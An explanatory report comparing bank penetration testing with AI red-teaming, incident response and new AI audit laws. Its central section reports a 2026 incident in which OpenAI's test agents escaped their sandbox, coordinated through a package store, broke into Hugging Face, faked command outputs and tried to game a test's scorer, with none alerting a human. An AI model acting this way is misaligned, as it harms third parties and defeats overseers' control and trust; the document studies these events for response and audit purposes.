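The first stage is scoping. The regulator names the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system, and a small control group inside the bank proposes the computer systems behind each one. The two sides then agree what the testers will try to do, such as read confidential data, alter it or interrupt a service. The test uses live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. Within the bank, only the control group knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would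 to a real attack. The testers also need written permission, because without it they could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act.

An outside company then spends about ten weeks on threat intelligence. It studies the bank as an attacker would and writes scenarios based on real attacks, focusing on what is likely rather than everything that is possible. Real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, so the bank gives the company some inside information to compensate. If the company finds a serious vulnerability, it must tell the control group immediately. The bank may fix it at once, and the testers can later act as if it were still there.

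The attack itself takes about 14 weeks. A penetration testing company turns the scenarios into a plan, presents it to the regulator at a workshop and carries it out. The control group can halt the test whenever it seems likely to damage a system. If an attack would destroy something, the testers may stop once they could launch it.

Finally, the bank writes a plan for fixing what the testers found, and the regulator supervises the repairs. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) advises banks to check that each fix works and reduces their exposure, not just that it is in place.

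In 13 assessments in 2025, the testers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were familiar, such as unpatched systems, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. The tests are good at finding problems, but showing that they make banks safer would require comparing tested banks with similar untested ones, and the Bank of England does not provide that comparison.

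### What the testers' certificates require

Banks may hire only CBEST-accredited companies, which must also belong to CREST and follow its code of conduct. Each company must employ people with particular CREST certificates, who sign off all its major activities and reports. The scheme therefore seems to rely on certified people supervising the work rather than on every tester holding a certificate.

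Attack specialists need the certificate that CREST now calls Certified Red Team Specialist. Its exam has four parts.

| Part | Time | Marks needed | What the candidate does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 1 hour | 40 of 60 | Answers questions without notes or internet access |
| Written scenario | 2 hours | 80 of 120 | Scopes a simulated attack, manages its risks and reports on it |
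| Assault course | 3 hours, shared with the next part | 120 of 180 | Breaks into a practice company network |
| Tradecraft and operational security | – | 60 of 120 | Avoids detection during the attack |

Each candidate attacks a fresh copy of the same network, and software marks the practical parts automatically. The exam is cleverly designed to score stealth from the network's own detection results, so no expert has to judge it.

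Anyone may take the exam. CREST publishes no pass rate or number of holders with its description, so an outsider can't easily tell how selective the exam is. The OSCP, a better-known certificate from the training company OffSec, also requires candidates to break into practice machines.

A three-hour exam is a small sample of a 14-week attack, and the practice network was designed so that candidates could get in. CBEST partly makes up for this by also requiring a certified manager. CREST designed the manager's exam for people with experience of managing such exercises, to test whether they can run attacks in a "realistic, legal and safe manner". CREST says the exam's successor, Certified Red Team Manager, also covers planning, scoping and when to use different kinds of test.

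### The same stages for a chatbot

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that gives advice on diet and mood, and asks a red team to test it first.

Scoping a test of an AI system is harder than scoping one at a bank, where everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to alter payment records. A chatbot may give accurate advice on cutting calories, as its designers intended, but that advice could be dangerous for someone with a history of eating disorders. A red-teamer may have to impersonate such a user, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Before the test starts, somebody has to decide when ordinary help becomes a fault, and a developer, a psychologist and a user may reasonably disagree.

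Testers also need different threat intelligence, because this user isn't an attacker. A psychologist who knows how people with eating disorders talk about food would be much more useful than a report on criminal gangs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends consulting psychologists or sociologists about this sort of harm, and chemists or virologists when testing whether a model helps with weapons.

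However, such experts may know little about chatbots. In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an engineer on a therapy app said that psychologists had advised the team without being familiar with how generative AI works. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when they received them from a chatbot.

During testing, the chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. A misconfigured server will usually let a tester in on every attempt, so one demonstration settles the matter. But if the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain message 2% of the time, a tester who sends it 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the problem:

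0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular message 2% of the time, a tester would have to send that message 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. If users sent the same message 100,000 times, they would get the dangerous answer about 2,000 times.

Fixing the problem is also less certain. The bank can change a weak password or install a patch, but the chatbot's developer may have to retrain the model, which can alter answers that were fine. The red team then has to repeat its tests. Even 149 harmless answers in a row would only give it reasonable confidence that fewer than 2% of the chatbot's answers were still dangerous.

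Some AI weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have made little progress against images altered to fool image-recognition models, despite more than a decade of work. Security has a few similar problems, including Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Engineers deal with them by blocking known attacks, making other attacks harder and adding layers of protection. The same approach would suit the chatbot. For example, a separate filter could catch some of the dangerous answers it still gives after retraining.

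### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Most AI products consist of a model surrounded by ordinary software. An attacker will target the weakest part, so a team that tests only one of these isn't imitating a real attacker. Combining components that are each safe can also make a product unsafe.

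They also argue that extending security's practices and tools to AI should be quicker and cheaper than starting again. Security already has rules of engagement, ways to model attackers, procedures for disclosing weaknesses and well-maintained tools, and it has adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

A comparison of the attack stages covered in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams suggests that the two groups work separately. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning before an engagement or a systematic analysis of vulnerabilities. These findings describe publications and may not reflect practice, since a company's red team could plan carefully and never write a paper.

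Their example of poor disclosure is more convincing. Researchers found a way to extract a model's training data and told OpenAI, which fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Better coordination might have prevented this, and cybersecurity has had procedures for such coordination for years.

Those who disagree think AI needs its own disclosure centres and its own rules for rewarding people who report flaws. They worry that adopting security's habits would give a fast-changing field the wrong structure. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or the software. Their reply works well for an AI agent that can issue refunds, because a thief might both manipulate the model and exploit a badly protected account. It works less well for the diet chatbot, which could harm a user without anyone attacking it and with all its software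 working correctly.

It also doesn't fully cover cases where the model itself is the adversary. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues thought misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk, though they expected the concern to grow. A year later, agents in the UK institute's own tests used fake identities against a real software maintainer. The closest equivalent in security is the insider threat, and red teams at banks regularly imitate dishonest employees. But a bank's testers know what such an employee might want, while an AI red team may be trying to find out whether the model has any such goals.

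### Values and working conditions

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research examine AI red-teaming as a social practice in an essay with no data of its own. They ask who decides what counts as harm, who does the red-teaming and how it affects them.

They compare red-teaming with the early days of content moderation, when social media companies had their own employees judge posts largely by gut feeling. These employees often underestimated harms to groups they did not belong to. AI companies may be repeating this mistake. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4, but most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety (policing abuse on online services).

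The job can also be unpleasant. A red-teamer may spend the day imagining what an abuser would ask for and then reading the answers. Content moderators with similar exposure have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, but there was little research on red-teamers when Gillespie and colleagues published their essay. They are rightly sceptical of organisers who say an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people may have other reasons not to ask for help.

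Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. More than half had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers.

The interviewees had often met resistance from their own organisations. Red-teaming usually started after developers had built the product, when a serious finding would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of testing, one red-teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders, known as the "blue team", win. Another team paused the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and the team's leaders were furious and ordered it to stop the attacks.

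Some organisations aimed only to meet regulators' minimum requirements. A tester of a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the keywords. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

Red teams also had little power. One consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers. One researcher also said that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model attacked it less creatively and more predictably.

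This sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through earlier ones. The keyword lists also reflect China's controls on online content. But teams everywhere face pressure to finish products on time. A certificate would not have helped the team whose boss wanted the defenders to win, apparently because its attacks had been too successful.

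CBEST requires testing companies to tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. The bank must report to CREST any testers who manipulate the results. An AI red-teamer employed by a developer may have no comparable body to tell, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from going public. This duty to report interference is probably the part of CBEST most worth copying, and copying it wouldn't require any agreement about how to attack a model.

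### How instructions change what red-teamers find

Even a well-protected red team's findings depend on what it is told to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions they reviewed ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and from a request to make the AI "behave badly" to detailed lists of harms with criteria for each.

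To measure the effect of such differences, Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute. An AI model rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For example, the broadest instructions on physical harm named only that category, while the most detailed named a particular poison.

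The same AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each set and used them against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the responses out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. Technical failures reduced the number of results to 20,812.

| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
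| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

More detailed instructions didn't have a consistent effect. They lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most detailed instructions worked best for psychological harm. A typical change in the harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change in the model under attack (1.31). A report that a red team found few problems is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions the team was given.

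The results for length, examples and definitions are less certain. Examples varied only between the five original instructions, so their apparent benefit could come from something else that the instructions with examples had in common. Attacks from the same set are also likely to resemble one another, but the statistical model has no separate term for each of the 45 sets, which probably makes the effect of length look more certain than it is. However, Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

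The experiment had no human red-teamers, and people might respond to examples quite differently, for instance by copying them and no longer exploring. It is more directly relevant to automated red-teaming, where people may contribute mainly by writing the instructions and checking the results. In interviews by Ren and colleagues, 11 of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Those tools have presumably improved since, and each improvement makes choosing the instructions a larger part of the job.

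### What a fair exam would need

The simplest AI red-team exam would copy CREST's assault course. Examiners could hide a password in a practice chatbot, tell candidates to extract it and let software mark the result.

The examiners would have to give every candidate identical instructions. If the pass mark were 18 successes in 100 attempts, then on the averages that Feffer and colleagues found, the same AI attacker would pass with instructions that included examples and fail with instructions that didn't. Two certifying bodies with the same pass mark could easily hold their candidates to different standards if their instructions differed.

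They would also have to allow for luck. If a candidate finds an approach that works 30% of the time and tries it three times, there is a 34% chance that it fails every time. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%. CREST's practice networks are much more predictable, so its examiners can worry less about luck.

A better exam would make the chatbot's variability part of the test. Examiners could prepare a model that breaks a rule at a rate they have measured over thousands of runs, then ask candidates to estimate that rate and say how sure they are. Software could mark this exam too. A single forbidden answer shows that a weakness exists, but a developer deciding whether to delay a release also needs to know how many users will encounter it.

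An exam with fixed instructions doesn't test an important skill, though, because red-teamers at work often help decide what to look for. A written scenario like CREST's could partly solve this. Candidates could read a description of the diet chatbot, write the scope and instructions for a red team, and explain which harms those instructions would miss. Examiners could consistently penalise someone who forgot vulnerable users or set no rule for stopping the test. They would find it much harder to mark a candidate who could defend drawing the line between helpful and harmful diet advice in a different place from the examiner.

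An employer can judge an AI red-team certificate by checking how much of this its exam includes. A certificate that requires only one successful attack on a chatbot is little evidence that its holder can scope a test, measure a failure or recognise a harm that nobody listed in advance. For biological or psychological harms, the employer will need a biologist or psychologist on the team, whatever certificates the red-teamers hold.

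## Incident response: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Incident responders deal with intruders who, unlike red-teamers, have no permission to break in, and much of their job follows a written procedure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ordinary response skills were enough to stop the agents and trace them to OpenAI. Working out why about 700 agents had joined the attack required researchers, and their answer is still uncertain.

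### The standard procedure

Responders prepare by collecting logs and deciding in advance whom to call. When they detect an intrusion, they contain it, remove the intruder's access, restore the damaged systems and review what went wrong. NIST's 2012 guide presented these steps as a cycle carried out by a separate team, because incidents were fairly rare at the time and recovery usually took a day or two.

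Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), treats response as part of an organisation's everyday risk management. It groups the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers containing and removing them, and Recover covers restoring systems. Responders should often share lessons immediately instead of saving them for a final review. The work also involves many people beyond the response team, such as managers, lawyers and outside specialists.

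Nelson and colleagues left out detailed instructions because the details change too often and differ too much between organisations. An employer can use the guidance to teach a new responder what has to happen, but needs to write the detailed instructions for its own systems itself.

The guidance defines an incident as something that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks a law, a security policy or a rule on acceptable use. This definition is easy to apply to a thief with a stolen password, but harder to apply to a company's own AI agent, which may do something nobody expected with a password the company gave it.

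### Two alerts before the breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software weaknesses, with the company's usual cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without open internet access. But in May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month.

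On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package store to leave each other messages. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' passwords and fixed the weakness. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

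The responders followed the standard procedure fairly well in July, but they removed one weakness without changing the behaviour that exploited it. A human intruder who loses access has to find a way back in, whereas OpenAI itself launched tens of thousands of new agents. OpenAI had also trained its internal research model, which later led the attack, when the earlier message board and internet access were available. The model may have learned to look for them, and OpenAI would have to change its training to fix that.

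IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives the security profession's view in its title. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Both views seem right. The on-call staff did not need a theory of AI behaviour to pause a test that was misusing shared systems. But someone who understood the agents might have seen in June why the messages mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that this was not apparent to its incident response leaders in early July.

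### Who did what

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who did the work | Were ordinary response skills enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts off their access | Hugging Face's staff, with AI tools | Yes |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | Hugging Face | Yes |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI gets an alert, links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and stops the tests | OpenAI's responders, with help from Hugging Face | Yes |
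| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | OpenAI | Yes |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, and stops training the model on 25 July | Several OpenAI teams | Partly |
| July–August | Investigators reconstruct the intrusion and software makers fix weaknesses | OpenAI, the security company CrowdStrike and the package store's developer | Mostly |
| 29 July–26 August | Investigators study the agents' reasoning | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | No |
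| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish a joint one | All three organisations | Only for the technical findings |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. An account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) says the company's staff later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents took a familiar route through the company's systems. Elastic says its existing rules already check for such behaviour, though it sells the software that uses them.

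OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later its responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its investigation, and had also seen the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail. Once the two companies were talking, any trained responder could have compared their findings.

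Containment was slightly harder. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped another saved version. Responders need a list of every model to switch off, and somebody who knows how the models were trained has to write it.

### Reading 70,000 messages

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to explain why the agents carried out the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

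The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many were several million tokens long. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of that length would take one person more than 30 working years, and the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, since copies of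 it had taken part in the attack.

Some of the work was easier to check. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested they contained only about 30% of the messages about the attack. OpenAI then invited the investigators back for a third visit and gave them a much larger set. To test whether it was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. A technician could run this test from written instructions, and it would be useful in almost any similar investigation.

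In the fuller set, investigators also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of some of their commands. The examples they found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators might have missed more skilful tampering. Responders are used to intruders who alter logs, but here the altered records were also the main evidence of what the agents had been thinking.

OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, and could remove confidential information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and their openness about this makes the findings easier to trust. Still,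 an investigator who needs a company's invitation is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues thought most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software decided whether an agent had passed.

In ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string of text. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete this way. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the string. They hoped private data at Hugging Face would help them fool this check. OpenAI's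 version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated string.

This is good evidence for the investigators' view, because agents that could already calculate the answer had little reason to steal it. The agents' written reasoning also supports that view. They tried hard to falsify records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, which they seemed to assume the scorer would not read. They therefore had little reason to invent motives there, although written reasoning can still leave out some of what influences a model's behavior.

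The figures are weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the motives of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 had both motives. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

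The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and a fairly ordinary error could change the result. Suppose 45 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and 45 mainly wanted solutions. If the model mislabelled a third of the solution-seekers and made no other mistakes, the counts would be 60 and 30, the same as the actual result. Agents that joined at other times may also have had different motives.

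The agents' influence on one another explains some of the rest. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, participation among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The model labelled 25 of the 100 agents as following another agent's assignment and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, including one that then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did so.

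The agents were therefore very likely trying to cheat on a test, not specifically to harm Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators all reached this conclusion, and they did not all rely on the same records. The most common main aim was probably to understand the scorer, but this is less certain. The 60% figure is too rough to support a decision by itself.

Two people could independently label 50 transcripts and compare their answers with the model's to check how reliable the labels are. Even better, researchers could run an experiment in which they give new agents the scorer's code and see whether the agents still try to break into other systems. Wijk and colleagues could not try this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the breach. The containment was sensible, but investigators also needed the model as evidence. A response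 plan for AI incidents should specify who may run a dangerous model again, and under what conditions, so that investigators can test their explanations.

What OpenAI should change depends on the agents' motives. Hiding the solutions better might help if the agents were looking for them, but removing impossible tasks and explaining the scoring might help more if they were trying to understand the scorer. Neither change would stop agents that join an attack because others are already doing it.

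### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role within about a day of the alert on 19 July. Notification was much slower in a case involving an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June and was discovered in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery.

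Investigators may have needed time to work out what had happened, but whoever sends an early warning can say that the facts are still unclear. Looking up a system's owner and contacting them takes no research judgment. A written rule could name the person responsible, set a deadline counted from discovery, and require a second message once the investigators know more.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The law's definition of an incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

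It would be hard to say whether the Hugging Face breach met that last condition. The agents faked records to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer would have to decide whether this amounted to deceiving OpenAI and how much it revealed about the risk of a catastrophe. Filling in the form is easy to learn, but deciding whether to send it could require much the same research as METR's investigation.

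The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is easier for responders to apply. Companies that sign it promise an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Responders can usually recognise a breach before they know why it happened.

### Playbooks and specialist teams

A playbook is a set of instructions for handling a particular kind of incident. In 2025, CISA published a voluntary one for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It mostly helps organisations decide what to tell one another.

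OpenAI's new plan deals more directly with misbehaving models. It will assign severity levels to warning signs such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will specify which teams must respond and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify others or approve a restart. The most severe alerts now reach someone at any hour. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

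The 30-minute rule is a good way to manage without an expert. The responders on 27 June had to decide whether the agents' behaviour was serious enough to stop a test. Under the new rule, they would only have to decide whether a severe alert was real, and a pause gives a researcher time to investigate. But the rule depends on someone ranking the behaviour correctly in advance, and OpenAI was still developing its ranking in August. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's claims.

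Carnegie Mellon University set up a specialist team for AI security incidents in 2023, at the institute that has run a computer security coordination centre since 1988. Such teams receive reports of weaknesses, confirm them and bring the affected companies together. OpenAI needed this kind of coordination when it reported flaws in the package store to the store's developer. People who already do this work for ordinary software could probably learn to do it for AI quickly.

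They would need other help to explain an agent's behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR has proposed questions for independent investigators, including which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The July investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

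A developer could train responders to answer the first two questions from its records. For the other questions, it should have a researcher on call who knows how the models were trained. It should also arrange access for outside investigators before an incident, perhaps through a reserve of experts. Responders could practise on the alert of 27 June, with the later events hidden, and instructors could see who stops the test.

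## Audit laws in California and Illinois and the supply of auditors

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach could enter OpenAI's offices only because OpenAI invited them. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to let in an independent auditor every year. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. No agreed way to train or certify these auditors exists yet.

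### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to also require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

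From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its security and its response to incidents. The company must also hire an auditor every year to check that it complies.

The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

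Much of this work is operational. An auditor can check from records whether the company reviewed its framework in the past year and ran the tests it had promised to run before a release. The law does not explicitly require auditors to assess whether those tests were any good, and each company sets its own thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds could comply fully.

But an auditor can't always avoid the question. Suppose a framework promises to assess whether each new model could help with cyberattacks, and the company spent one afternoon asking the model 20 easy questions. The auditor has to decide whether that counts as an assessment, and a checklist won't settle that unless the framework specified the test.

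The law requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It specifies no certificate or exam, and the experience requirement applies to the firm rather than to each auditor. A large accountancy firm could presumably qualify by hiring a few safety researchers as contractors, while excellent researchers who had just founded their own firm might have more trouble.

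The company chooses and pays the auditor. The law bans payments that depend on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit rules do not stop a dissatisfied company from hiring a different firm the following year.

### What California's registry records

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

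A registering auditor must give the agency its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it works, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also supply a standard operating procedure that cites any standards the auditor applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

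The registry therefore records what auditors declare without testing their competence. An auditor with no certificates can still register. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, but the firm itself judges whether they do. If someone complains, the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. It may also adopt further standards of competence, which could include a test.

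An earlier draft, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), was stricter. It would have required auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether they followed industry standards, and to document any claims about accuracy. It would also have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, whereas the enacted law only bans seeking or accepting one during the audit. The enacted rule probably makes auditing more attractive to researchers who may want to work at an AI laboratory later, but it also gives auditors who hope to join a client soon after the audit a reason to be lenient.

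The law makes its independence rules easier for licensed accountants, who meet them by following their own profession's standards. But an accountancy licence doesn't show that its holder can interpret a test for deception in an AI model.

SB 813 is closer to accreditation. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), by 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have technically expert staff and are independent of the companies they assess.

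This requires officials to recognise research judgment, which they will find difficult without expert help. The law provides some help by requiring working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version would have created a state commission to publish standards for AI audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead requires the agency to consider existing standards.

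Developers do not have to use a designated organisation. An earlier draft of the bill, included in CalMatters' record, gave them a strong incentive to do so. If a person sued over an injury caused by a certified AI model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so it is hard to predict how many developers will want one.

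| Law | What it sets up | Who judges the auditor's competence in advance | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | A compulsory annual audit of each large frontier developer | Mainly the developer that hires the auditor | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary designation of expert organisations | The state agency | Criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration for covered audits | The auditing firm itself | Registry by 1 January 2029 |

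California's registry could open a year after the Illinois requirement begins, so the first Illinois auditors will probably work without it. Even after it opens, the registry may not cover an audit that only checks compliance with Illinois law, since "state law" in a California statute presumably means California's. Many firms will probably register anyway, because they will want to sell audits in both states.

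### A proposal for certifying frontier auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for increasing the supply of auditors. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, led the project. The plan includes tiered certificates with endorsements for specialties, a body to oversee auditors, and limited roles for researchers without certificates.

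Under a scheme like this, a junior auditor might be certified to check records and a senior one to lead an audit, with an endorsement in biology or cybersecurity. A virologist who spends two weeks a year judging test questions is unlikely to take an auditing exam, and the audit would be worse without her. Letting uncertified experts work under certified leads, as CBEST seems to do in its bank tests, avoids the barriers to entry that worried the US panel. The scheme would still need a rule for what happens when the virologist thinks a test is worthless and the certified lead wants to accept it.

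Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit can establish. Auditors need considerably different skills at each level.

At the first level, auditors examine a particular system within a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. This is roughly the most thorough auditing anyone does now. The work mostly requires people who can run evaluations and compare the results with the company's claims. At the second level, auditors examine the whole company and rely less on what it tells them. The team would also need people who can interview staff, read governance records and test information security, who are fairly easy to find outside AI.

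The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An auditor at the fourth could rule out significant deception by the company, perhaps with continuous monitoring. Researchers still have to invent many of the methods, so nobody could write a fair exam for this work today.

The Illinois audit partly resembles the second level, because it covers internal controls and gives auditors access to confidential records. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measurements, not only check the ones the company picked. That is a much larger job than checking compliance, mostly because it requires research judgment.

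The plan would also make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, by setting standard terms of engagement and requiring cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. California adopted a cooling-off period only for moves from companies to auditors. An auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if they had a significant part in the same work at the client during the previous 12 months.

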